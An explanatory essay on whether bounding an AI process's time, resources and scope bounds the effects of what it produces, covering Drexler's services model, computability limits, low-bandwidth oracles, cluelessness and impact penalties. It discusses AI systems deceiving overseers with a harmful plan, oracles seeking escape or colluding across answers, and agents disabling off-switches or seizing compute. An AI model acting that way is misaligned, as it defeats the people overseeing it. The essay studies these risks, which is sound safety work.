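# Bounded AI processes and the unbounded effects of what they produce

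## What a bounded AI process is and why its limits were thought to help

A bounded AI process is a run of an AI system that has a set task and fixed limits on its time, resources and scope, and that stops when it finishes or hits one of those limits. Most everyday uses of AI take this form, such as translating a document or writing a piece of software. Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, most prominently the engineer K. Eric Drexler, have argued that systems doing this kind of work need not be dangerous in the way that systems with open-ended goals might be, even if they are far more capable than humans. The argument is strong for the run itself, but it covers much less of what happens to the product, which can stay in use for years.

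Suppose a company wants a program to calculate its wages. It gives the job to a coding agent, an AI system with tools that let it edit files and run code. The agent works for twenty minutes, writes a payroll script, tests it on some old time sheets and stops. The company then schedules the script to run every night, when it reads the day's time sheets, works out what each person has earned and sends the amounts to the bank. Five years later the script is still running, and the agent has had no part in it since the day it was written.

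Twenty minutes is a realistic length for such a run, though a long one. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic timed its coding agent, Claude Code, from when it started work on a request until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

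Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Saving a payroll script would presumably count as reversible, since anyone at the company with access can delete the file, but the script lasts because nobody sees a reason to delete it.

### Process, artifact and consequence

In this example, the process is the agent's twenty minutes of work, and the artifact is the script. An artifact is anything a process leaves behind that people or machines can use, run, read or copy after the process stops. A consequence is a difference that the process or its artifact makes to the world, compared with what would have happened if the process had not run. So if the company would otherwise have hired a programmer who made the same mistakes, those mistakes are not consequences of using the agent.

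All four limits apply to the process. The task limit sets what the agent has to produce, here a working payroll script. The time limit sets when the run must end. The resource limit caps what the run may use, such as computing power or money. The scope limit sets what the agent may touch while it works, perhaps one folder of files and nothing at the bank.

Now suppose the script miscounts overtime that runs past midnight, and so underpays each night worker by $3 a shift. With 40 people on the night shift, that comes to $120 a night, or about $44,000 a year. The agent's test missed the fault because the old time sheets it used happened to contain no overtime past midnight.

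The agent stayed within all its limits, finishing on time and within budget without accessing the bank. The script accesses the bank with the company's permission, and it will run as long as it stays on the schedule.

### Episodes and reinforcement learning

A second kind of limit comes from the way developers train AI systems. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that behaviour which earned a high reward becomes more likely. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training computes that reward. If an episode has T steps and step t earns r_t, then in the simplest case the total is

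R = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

and nothing that happens after step T appears in the sum. A developer might train a coding agent by having it write a script, running the script against a set of tests and rewarding the agent for each test the script passes. The episode ends there. What the script would have done in its third year of service does not enter the reward, and in practice the script never gets a third year, because the developer throws it away.

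A bounded process often resembles a training episode, but the agent's twenty minutes at the payroll company took place after training. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) stresses that rewards shape what a system learns and play no role when the trained system performs a task. The payroll agent receives no reward for its script. It does whatever its training disposed it to do, and whether training on short episodes disposes a system to consider nothing beyond the end of the job is an empirical question.

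### Drexler's AI services

Drexler wrote the report at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, largely in response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of advanced AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). In that picture, the AI is an agent with goals, and a very wide range of goals would give it the same intermediate aims: staying in operation, keeping its goals intact, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Even a narrow goal can produce such aims. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

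Drexler's alternative starts from the tasks AI systems already perform for people, which he calls services. In a talk with the same title as his report, Drexler (2018) described a service as doing something that someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". The wording now in common use comes from AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. It defines a service as delivering "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum, repeats that definition and contrasts a service with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

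A service in this sense can be extremely capable. Drexler's favourite example is translation, where the job ends when the system outputs the translated text. A better translator would know more history, more chemistry and more about human motives, but Drexler argues that this knowledge would not give the system any goal beyond translating the text in front of it. A service can also be an agent. A self-driving car plans and acts in the world, and Drexler counts it as a service because its tasks and goals are bounded. He expects that such services, including the service of developing new ones, could together perform every task that people might want a single general-purpose agent for.

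Drexler argues that boundedness would keep such systems from pursuing Bostrom's intermediate aims, because Bostrom's argument assumes that the agent's final goals concern the future. A system whose goal is complete once it has translated a sentence has no use for resources next year, and acquiring them would take effort away from the translation. Similarly, if the payroll agent copied itself to another server, it would use up some of its twenty minutes without improving the script.

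Shah adds that the intermediate aims drop out unless they help with the task before the bound. An agent with twenty minutes might still gain from seizing extra computing power in the second minute. A short time limit therefore removes the motive for long campaigns but leaves some motive for quick seizures like this one, which a limit on resources or scope would have to address.

### What goes unoptimized can still happen

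The report's discussion of optimization bears most directly on lasting effects. Optimization is the search among possible systems or outputs for the ones that score best on some objective. Drexler argues that stronger optimization makes AI systems less dangerous when the task is bounded, although writers on AI risk had often assumed that it makes them more dangerous. A race car cannot carry a load of passengers because designing it for speed removed whatever speed did not require. Drexler expects that AI components heavily optimized for a task would likewise have no spare capacity for unrelated aims such as world domination.

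He then extends the argument from abilities to effects. If the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, remote and long-term effects "will contribute no value" and so will be "unintended, not actively optimized". He says the same of nearby side effects that fall outside the task.

If V(x) is the value that an output x earns within the bounds, and L(x) is everything x leads to afterwards, then a system that optimizes a bounded objective picks the x with the highest V(x), regardless of L(x). It therefore has no reason to search for outputs with a particular long-term result. It would not, for instance, hide a back door in the payroll script to return to the company's network next year. This is a substantial benefit if the objective really is bounded, because the worst scenarios in the literature involve a capable system applying all its ability to the distant future.

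But the argument doesn't show that L(x) is small. It covers only what the system selects for, and an output can also have effects that nobody selected for. Two payroll scripts can get the same V on the old time sheets even though only one pays the night shift correctly. Chance then determines which script the company gets, and the effects recur every night. Pressure to do the bounded task well can even make matters worse. Writing this year's tax rates directly into the code saves a few minutes of a twenty-minute job, but it produces wrong payslips as soon as the rates change.

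Drexler's answer to harmful side effects requires a condition beyond the bounds themselves. The objective must also penalize resource use and unintended effects that people care about, so that it becomes V(x) minus a penalty. He argues that stronger optimization will then tend to actively reduce those effects.

The difficulty is deciding which effects the penalty should cover. If it covers only effects within the twenty minutes, it misses the underpaid overtime. If it covers five years of payslips, the objective is no longer bounded in time, and something has to predict those payslips. Drexler suggests using models that predict what people would approve of, but he grants that such models may miss unpredictable consequences. The overtime fault is one example, since anyone at the company would have objected to it but no one foresaw it.

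The writer Wei Dai raised a harder case in the comments under Shah's summary. If someone asks a bounded planning service for a plan to cure cancer, Wei Dai asked, why would its being bounded prevent it from producing a plan that causes human extinction and deceives the people who might stop it? Wei Dai was imagining a planner whose output goes straight to other machines without a human reading it first. Shah conceded that he had put his earlier point wrongly. He replied that the dangerous aims had moved "one level up", from the service to the plan it wrote. He thought this made them easier to deal with, since people can inspect a plan and can ask for one based on a sensible interpretation of the request, but he said that he could not really explain why he thought so.

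Part of the disagreement comes from treating a bounded run and a bounded objective as the same property. A planner can finish in a minute and still score its plans by what they would bring about over decades. Its objective is then not bounded in the sense that Drexler's argument about long-term effects requires. The payroll agent may be bounded in both respects, but its script still underpays people. With the cancer plan, the harm could be part of why the plan scored highly.

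### Drexler's own reservations

Drexler writes that keeping to the services model "by no means guarantees benign behaviors or favorable world outcomes", even when people apply it with good intentions. He gives the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included keeping people in conversation for as long as possible. He also devotes a section of the report to the risks of services. People could use them to build dangerous agents, or to do deliberate harm more effectively. Some services would threaten jobs, privacy or military security while doing what their buyers wanted, and others would be addictive and please the people they harm. Interacting services might also begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed, and Drexler sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

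These are large concessions, and most of them concern how people use capable services. The payroll fault does not fit any of them well, because the company is honest, the script is ordinary, and no agent emerges. For faults like this, Drexler relies mainly on good engineering practice, and he argues that stable, single-purpose products have the advantage that developers can test them extensively before release. That may well be right, but it makes safety depend on the quality of the testing rather than on the limits on the process.

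Limiting an AI process surely limits the size and duration of its effects to some extent. Twenty minutes of computation can only do so much, and a system that gains nothing from next year's events has no motive to arrange them. Yet the payroll script went wrong for five years without a large computation or a motive. How much the limits help depends on how far each one constrains effects after the run ends, and on whether real systems have the bounded objectives that Drexler's argument assumes. Where the limits no longer constrain the effects, their size and duration also depend on what people can still check or restrict once the artifact exists.

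## What a limit on computation says about the output

It is tempting to argue from a bounded process to bounded effects in a few short steps:

1. The process stops.
2. Something that has stopped cannot act.
3. Only acts have consequences.
4. So the consequences of the process are limited.

The payroll agent stopped after twenty minutes, and it can do nothing in the script's fifth year. The problem is the claim that only acts have consequences, which can be read in two ways. If writing the script counts as an act, the claim may well be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because an act can have consequences long after it is over. If the claim means that something must be acting when a consequence occurs, that something need not be the agent. Here it is the script, which reads the time sheets and pays people every night.

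The artifact need not be a program. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) simulated an Oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions, using a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. In most rounds, the Oracle shut down before the public read its prediction. Investors and customers then reacted to the prediction, which made a company's profit 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6, and was predicted to earn 6, earned 7.8. Armstrong and O'Rourke chose those percentages themselves, so the simulation is not evidence about real investors, but it shows how a system's output can change the result after the system has shut down.

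### Short programs, long runs

Twenty minutes of computation is finite, so one might expect a formula that converts the length of the process into a maximum running time for any program it writes.

The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of n states. A table lists, for pairs of state and symbol, what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine halts when it reaches a pair that has no entry. Each step writes at most one symbol, so a process of T steps writes at most T symbols.

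A limit on a process's computation firmly limits the length of the program it can output, but barely limits how long that program can run. For example, a Turing machine can run forever with a single table entry, "on reading 0 in state A, write 0, move right and stay in state A." Started in state A on a blank tape (all 0s), it never stops moving right.

Forbidding endless loops does little to limit how long a machine can run. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a machine with n states can run on a blank tape before halting. The answer is the busy beaver function S(n), whose first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that the fifth is 47,176,870.

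A five-state machine has ten table entries, and each entry is either blank or one of 20 instructions. That makes 21^10 possible tables, or about 16.7 trillion, so 44 bits are enough to identify any one of them. A process could write down the winning machine in 44 bits, and the machine would then run for more than a million times that many steps before halting with 4,098 ones on its tape.

With a sixth state, the description grows to 56 bits. Nobody knows S(6), but the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page lists a lower bound of about 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8, where 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below it. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that an older, far smaller bound from 2022 had more digits than the universe has atoms.

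S(n) grows so fast that no computable function f(n) is always at least as large. If such a function existed, one could find out whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for f(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt. This would solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

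Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* also gives the stronger result that S(n) eventually exceeds every computable function and stays above it. For any computable f, a machine can write n on its tape, compute f(n) and then idle for more than f(n) steps. Writing n takes about log n states and computing f takes a fixed number, so for large n the whole machine needs far fewer than n states but still runs for more than f(n) steps.

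An n-state machine takes roughly n log₂ n bits to write down, so a process with a larger T can write a machine with more states. As a result, no formula based on T, such as 1,000 × T or 2^T, gives an upper limit on the running time of every halting program the process might write.

These results assume an endless tape. A real computer with m bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^m configurations, so it must halt or start repeating itself within that many steps. For only 1,000 bits, that is about 10^301 steps, which is too many to be useful as a safety limit. In practice, a program stops running because the power fails, a disk breaks or somebody turns it off, and the time limit on the AI process that produced the program controls none of these.

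How long a program runs also doesn't determine how large its effect is. The five-state winner only rewrites symbols on a tape for 47 million steps, while the payroll script might underpay 40 people by running for a few seconds a night. The busy beaver function rules out a general guarantee, but it is no reason to think that a typical program written in twenty minutes is dangerous.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

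The company can still examine the script before scheduling it. Computability theory also limits what that examination can establish, though writers on AI have sometimes overstated the limit.

Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, states that no algorithm can always determine whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of adding 1 to any number. It is easy to write a program that does this, but no algorithm can always determine whether a given program does it. The theorem applies to what programs compute, not to facts about their text, such as the number of lines, which are easy to check.

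The proof shows that a perfect checker would solve the halting problem. For any program P that never touches the wages itself, one can write a payroll script that runs P and then, if P halts, sends everyone's wages to a stranger. The script misdirects the wages exactly when P halts. A checker that could always tell whether a script misdirects wages could therefore determine whether any given P halts, which no algorithm can do.

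In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used an argument of this kind to conclude that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligent AI will be contained. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints one sentence and ends is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

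Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this, and assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its operation. CSER replied that engineers could build one that does not. That reply seems right for the payroll script, since the company doesn't need a script that first runs an unknown P. It is less reassuring for coding agents, whose job includes running whatever programs their users give them.

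Others have drawn different lessons from the same theorem. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that it cannot settle in general whether we can decide if a machine is contained or moral. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and conclude that developers should build a guarantee of alignment into a system's architecture. They also propose that every model should halt after a finite number of steps. Each run would then be bounded, but the model could still write a program that runs forever.

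No algorithm settles the halting problem for all Turing machines, but Blanchard and colleagues settled it for every machine with five states. After removing duplicates and irrelevant variants, they had 181,385,789 machines to consider. They wrote a series of methods that each settled a large family of machines and returned "unknown" for the rest. These methods left only 13 machines undecided, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found out that it never halts just by running it.

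On October 30, 2026, the bbchallenge wiki still listed 608 six-state Turing machines for which it was undecided whether they halt, counting equivalent machines once. One of them, nicknamed Antihydra, runs forever only if an unproved conjecture about a simple sequence of numbers is true. So a program that fits in 56 bits can be harder to check than one with thousands of lines.

The company has an advantage over the mathematicians, though, because it needs only one good script, while they must settle every machine on the list. It can also reject any script it can't understand and ask for a plainer one. How well proofs about particular programs work in practice is a separate matter.

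### Programs that copy themselves

The process can also write a program that copies itself. The size of that program is then an even weaker indication of the size of its effects than it is for a single program on a single machine.

Self-copying can look impossible, because the program would seem to need a full description of itself, including the description, and so on without end. The way out is to use one piece of text twice, first as an instruction and then as material to copy. A version in English is:

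Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction produces the same line again. A program can likewise reproduce its own code, and if it can also send that code to another computer that will run it, each copy can make more copies.

The Slammer worm, which a human programmer released in January 2003, was 376 bytes long. It infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). Early on, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, 2003, by the same researchers).

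At that pace, going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes. The actual spread slowed after about three minutes because parts of the network had no bandwidth left for more copies. The worm's growth depended on the network's capacity and on how many vulnerable machines it could find, neither of which depended on how long its author spent writing the 376 bytes.

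### What the limits do cap

A limit on computation restricts how many candidate outputs a process can test. Each test takes at least one step, so a process of T steps can test at most T candidates. At a billion tests a second, a twenty-minute run can test about 1.2 trillion, or roughly 2^40. An agent trying to guess a random 128-bit key could try only about one in 2^88 of the possible keys in that time. If trial and error is the only way to find a harmful output among that many possibilities, a short run will almost certainly miss it.

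Problems that can be solved by trial and error often have better methods too, and these can turn up unexpectedly. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting takes 2^n tests. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero, and researchers had used it to argue that many other problems were hard too. AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an algorithm whose step count has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, and OpenAI published another algorithm that also refutes the hypothesis.

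The practical limits on search have hardly moved. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's algorithm brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, among others. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it still amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. But anyone who derived a permanent cap on search from the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) no longer has one. A time limit fixes the number of steps a system can take, but what it can find in those steps depends on the methods available to it.

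An AI system also begins its run with whatever it learned in training. If training taught the payroll agent a clever technique, the agent doesn't have to rediscover it, and the twenty-minute limit doesn't cover the computation used in training.

A time limit also caps the length of the output. An agent that writes 100 characters a second can produce at most 120,000 in twenty minutes. That is too few to write a separate response for each of a million situations, though a short general rule might cover them all. It is still about 300 times the length of the Slammer worm.

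The limit on adaptation may matter most for safety. Once the agent has stopped, it cannot notice that someone has found the overtime fault or resist the repair. The script may contain responses to events, but the agent had to choose them during its twenty minutes, using what it knew then. People who want to correct the script can study a fixed text for as long as they like. This advantage weakens if the artifact can itself learn or plan.

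### Low-bandwidth oracles

The cap on length becomes much more useful when it is very tight. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a low-bandwidth Oracle, which can answer only from a short list its operators have approved. They assumed that the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and that some message would persuade people to release it. If that message isn't on the list, the Oracle can't send it. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

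An answer of k bits selects one of 2^k outputs, which limits how much the Oracle can influence what happens. Suppose an answer picked at random from those outputs would lead to disaster with probability p. The probability under the worst answer can't exceed the sum over all the answers, which is 2^k × p. If p is one in a million, an Oracle with a one-bit answer can raise the risk to at most two in a million. With ten bits the limit is about one in a thousand, and with 20 bits it exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. The Slammer worm was 3,008 bits long, and an output channel wide enough for a payroll script could carry it.

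The bound limits the Oracle's power to select an answer, but the stakes depend on the question and can be very large. If a mayor asks whether to evacuate a city before a hurricane, the answer is one bit, and hundreds of thousands of people leave or stay because of it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against a related kind of question, where giving an answer helps make it true. An Oracle that names next week's best-performing stock may set off the buying that raises its price. They recommend questions for which the best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

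Several short answers can add up to a long one. Suppose the operators are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the reply needs ten bits. They could ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem with this if the operators can check the first half, reward that Oracle and shut it down before they consult the other. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, the two Oracles can jointly choose any of 1,024 ten-bit messages, and the operators have no reason to be confident that messages of that length are safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke also require that each Oracle care only about the reward for its next answer, since otherwise even a single Oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking replies.

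## Which consequences count as large, lasting or the system's own

The payroll fault lasts for years, but it costs a few dozen people a few dollars a shift, and a programmer could fix it in an afternoon. A one-bit answer about evacuating a city can move hundreds of thousands of people in a day. Calling both effects "unbounded" hides these differences. Consequences vary in duration, reach (how many people or systems they touch), magnitude (how much they matter to those they touch) and reversibility (how fully anyone can undo them).

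An effect can be extreme in duration, reach, size or irreversibility and unremarkable in the others. A misspelled comment in the payroll script may stay there for 20 years, but it changes no payslips and anyone could correct it. A phone maker's update that turns the clock icon slightly the wrong blue may reach a billion phones, but the change is trivial and lasts only until the next morning. If a script sends the company's whole bank balance to one employee, who returns it within the hour, the effect is very large but also brief, local and reversible. If an assistant forwards the plans for a surprise party to the guest of honour, nobody can undo the disclosure, but it matters to only one person and only until the weekend.

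Duration and reversibility are the easiest to confuse. The overtime fault lasts because nobody looks for it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an AI agent's action exactly: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever restores it already has the authority to do so, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The payroll script meets all three on the day the agent saves it. After the first payday it fails the third, because the night workers have received too little money and lived on it. Back pay would compensate them without restoring what they had.

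Effects also become harder to undo as other people build on them. In tests on small files, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy recovered the original text but erased whatever a colleague had added since. Classifying actions by how hard they are to undo is also contentious. Sufi reviewed 148 of their draft ratings with an AI's help, leaving 75 unchanged and moving 67 to a class for actions that are harder to undo.

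Magnitude and reversibility are distinct for the worst outcomes too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that humanity could recover from some civilization-wide catastrophes, but that people might permanently lose control of their future through gradual delegation, without any disaster.

### Steered, foreseen and incidental consequences

Whether a consequence is the system's own, in more than a trivial sense, depends on how it came about. A consequence is steered if the process selected its output to cause it, foreseen if the process predicted it but did not select for it, and incidental if the process did neither.

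The payroll agent chose its script because the script gave correct results on the old time sheets, so those results are steered. If the agent also hard-coded this year's tax rates, knowing that they would change in January, then the wrong payslips in January are foreseen. The overtime fault is incidental. A rough test for steering is whether the agent would have written something else if the effect had not followed. The January payslips fail this test because the agent hard-coded the rates to save time and would have done so even if the payslips had stayed correct.

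The artifact doesn't always show whether the process that made it was steering towards harm. A back door in the script might come from an insecure example that the agent copied or from a plan to return to the company's network, and the code could be identical. The difference still matters, because a process that steers towards harm can also choose a harm that the company's tests won't catch.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind safety researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) draw their main distinction differently. They call it misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system does not know that harm will follow. They expect testing and other ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe harm from mistakes, because no adversary is involved. Under their definition, the January payslips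 could count as misalignment, as would a deliberate back door, but Drexler's argument about bounded objectives covers only the back door. Foreseen harm is an awkward middle case, because the agent knows about the problem but its objective gives the problem no weight.

### Why no act has strictly bounded consequences

A strict limit on consequences is impossible for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people have almost no idea what most of their acts lead to. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, many acts influence which people are later born, either directly or through a chain of small causes. Those people and their descendants do things that others would not have done, so the foreseeable effects of an act are a tiny fraction of the total. Lenman was arguing against consequentialism,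 the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. If it were true, he argued, nobody could really tell whether Hitler acted wrongly, so it must be false.

A chain of consequences can start with a trivial act. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. Both then reach every later point of their journeys at a slightly different time, and they delay or hurry others by a few seconds. Some of those others will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. A payroll script could have the same effect by making one worker pause over a payslip.

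Greaves argues that such effects don't fade over time, because the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation. The good and bad effects need not cancel out either. If an act has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the average size of the total grows with the square root of n. For a million such effects, that average is about 800 units, which could easily outweigh the benefit of crossing the road safely.

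The consequences are unlimited whether the agent runs for twenty minutes, runs for twenty days or stays switched off, so a useful limit has to be weaker than a limit on all consequences.

### Weaker limits that survive

One option is to limit expected effects, which are effects weighted by their probability. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and neither story is more plausible. If both have probability p and the dictator does harm H, this possibility contributes pH − pH = 0 to the difference in expected value between the two acts. Greaves concludes that in cases like this, the foreseeable effects alone determine which act has the higher expected value. Foreseeable effects include very unlikely ones, as long as we know whether the act makes them more or less likely.

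Lenman rejects the principle behind this, which is to give possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. Applied without restriction, the principle contradicts itself. The probability that a book of unknown colour is red is 1/2 if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if the options are all the colours. Greaves agrees, but replies that some restricted version must be right, since medical statistics and everyday reasoning depend on it.

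In the road-crossing case the two stories mirror each other exactly, and equal probabilities seem hard to avoid.

Other cases have no such symmetry. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which changes the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that this is good for everyone else and that it is bad, and nobody knows how to weigh them. A new cancer treatment designed by an AI system would resemble the bed nets more than the road crossing. Greaves tentatively suggests representing such uncertainty with a set of probability functions that disagree about which act is better. A limit on expected effects would then have to hold under every function in the set, which is a demanding condition. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of case, which would leave even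 the road crossing in doubt.

Another option is to count fewer things as consequences. Alan Hájek, in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, considers counting only short-term consequences, described in not too much detail. For bounded processes, that would exclude by definition the lasting effects that create the problem. The MIT notes mention a different restriction, based on ordinary speech, in which a causal chain breaks when someone else acts voluntarily. On that view, the agent's responsibility for the script ends when the company decides to schedule it. Unfortunately, a planning system would also bear no responsibility for anything people did after reading its deceptive plan.

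A limit on steered effects works better. No process can steer towards what it cannot predict, so this limit excludes nearly all of Lenman's effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice narrowly wins. They argue that this should not count as high impact, because nobody could have predicted it. But a system that could predict the voter's reaction might have chosen the apricots to elect Alice. The range of effects that a system can steer therefore grows with its ability to predict, even if its time limit stays the same.

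Reversibility also remains a usable criterion, provided that one specifies what must be reversible. The company can restore last week's payroll file, even though nobody can undo the system's effects on which children are born.

### Turning impact into a number

Several researchers have tried to define impact precisely enough to subtract it from an AI system's reward. Armstrong and Levinstein start from

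U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact and μ sets how much impact counts. R compares the futures that are likely if the AI is switched on with those that are likely if it never is. Since the position of every atom will differ, they describe the world by a long list of variables, perhaps billions, ranging from the air pressure in Dhaka to the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values.

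This definition includes effects that occur after the run ends. But a useful payroll script also changes the future, and Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no safe value of μ between those at which the AI does nothing and those at which it does too much. One of their remedies is to exempt the AI's output from the penalty R. R would then discourage the payroll agent from seizing a server but would not count the script's effects. They acknowledge that the exemption confines the risk to the output, "which can still be very dangerous".

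Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by what an agent can no longer bring about. Let R(x; y) be a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. If s is the current state and s′ is a baseline state for comparison, the penalty is

d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

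A penalty based on how many states the agent puts out of reach is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, is the same for both.

An agent's incentives depend on the baseline against which its effects are measured. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant has a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect its reward and then put the vase back to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes both incentives.

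Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward (with later reward discounted) that the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing,

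Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is now the ordinary task reward, λ sets the degree of caution and Scale(s) is typically the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅).

Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. A shortcut would break a machine and reduce one of them to 4. The penalty of 6 is divided by the scale of 20 and multiplied by λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, so the shortcut reduces the robot's reward by about 0.2. The formula counts gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes more able to pursue almost any goal.

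### Harm after the episode ends

Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt in the last step of its episode, and the vase falls off and breaks two steps later. A penalty that compares states only up to the last step does not count the breakage, because at that point the vase is intact with or without the agent's action. Similarly, none of the underpayment from the faulty payroll script has happened when the run ends, so the script gets the same penalty as a correct one.

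The Q values in Turner and colleagues' formula measure only what the agent itself could still achieve. In their experiments the agent can collect no auxiliary reward once the episode is over, so every Q_i is zero for an action that ends it. The penalty for finishing then equals Scale(s). With λ above 1 the agent never finishes its task. With λ below 1 it may finish, but the penalty for the last step is the same whether it leaves behind a good script or a bad one.

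A penalty can understate a delayed effect even within an episode. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be switched off unless it disables the switch in one of its first two steps. The only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step. At a discount of γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next. The penalty is the difference, only 1, although the choice is between staying on indefinitely and shutting down.

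### Comparing with simulated inaction

The proposed repair is to simulate what happens next. Starting from the state after the action, and again from the state after doing nothing, a model runs the world forward with the agent idle, and the penalty compares the two futures. The vase breaks in one and not in the other. Turner and colleagues compared the futures at a single later step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead gave each future the value

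(1 − γ)(V_0 + γV_1 + γ²V_2 + …)

where V_k is the value of the state k steps ahead, for instance how easily the agent could reach some other state from there.

For the payroll agent, an idle future is one in which the script runs every night without the agent. The comparison in principle covers all five years, but the discount acts as a soft deadline. At γ = 0.99 per night, a fault that first appears after two years has less than a thousandth of the weight of one that appears tonight. Moving γ closer to 1 helps only if the model is still accurate that far ahead.

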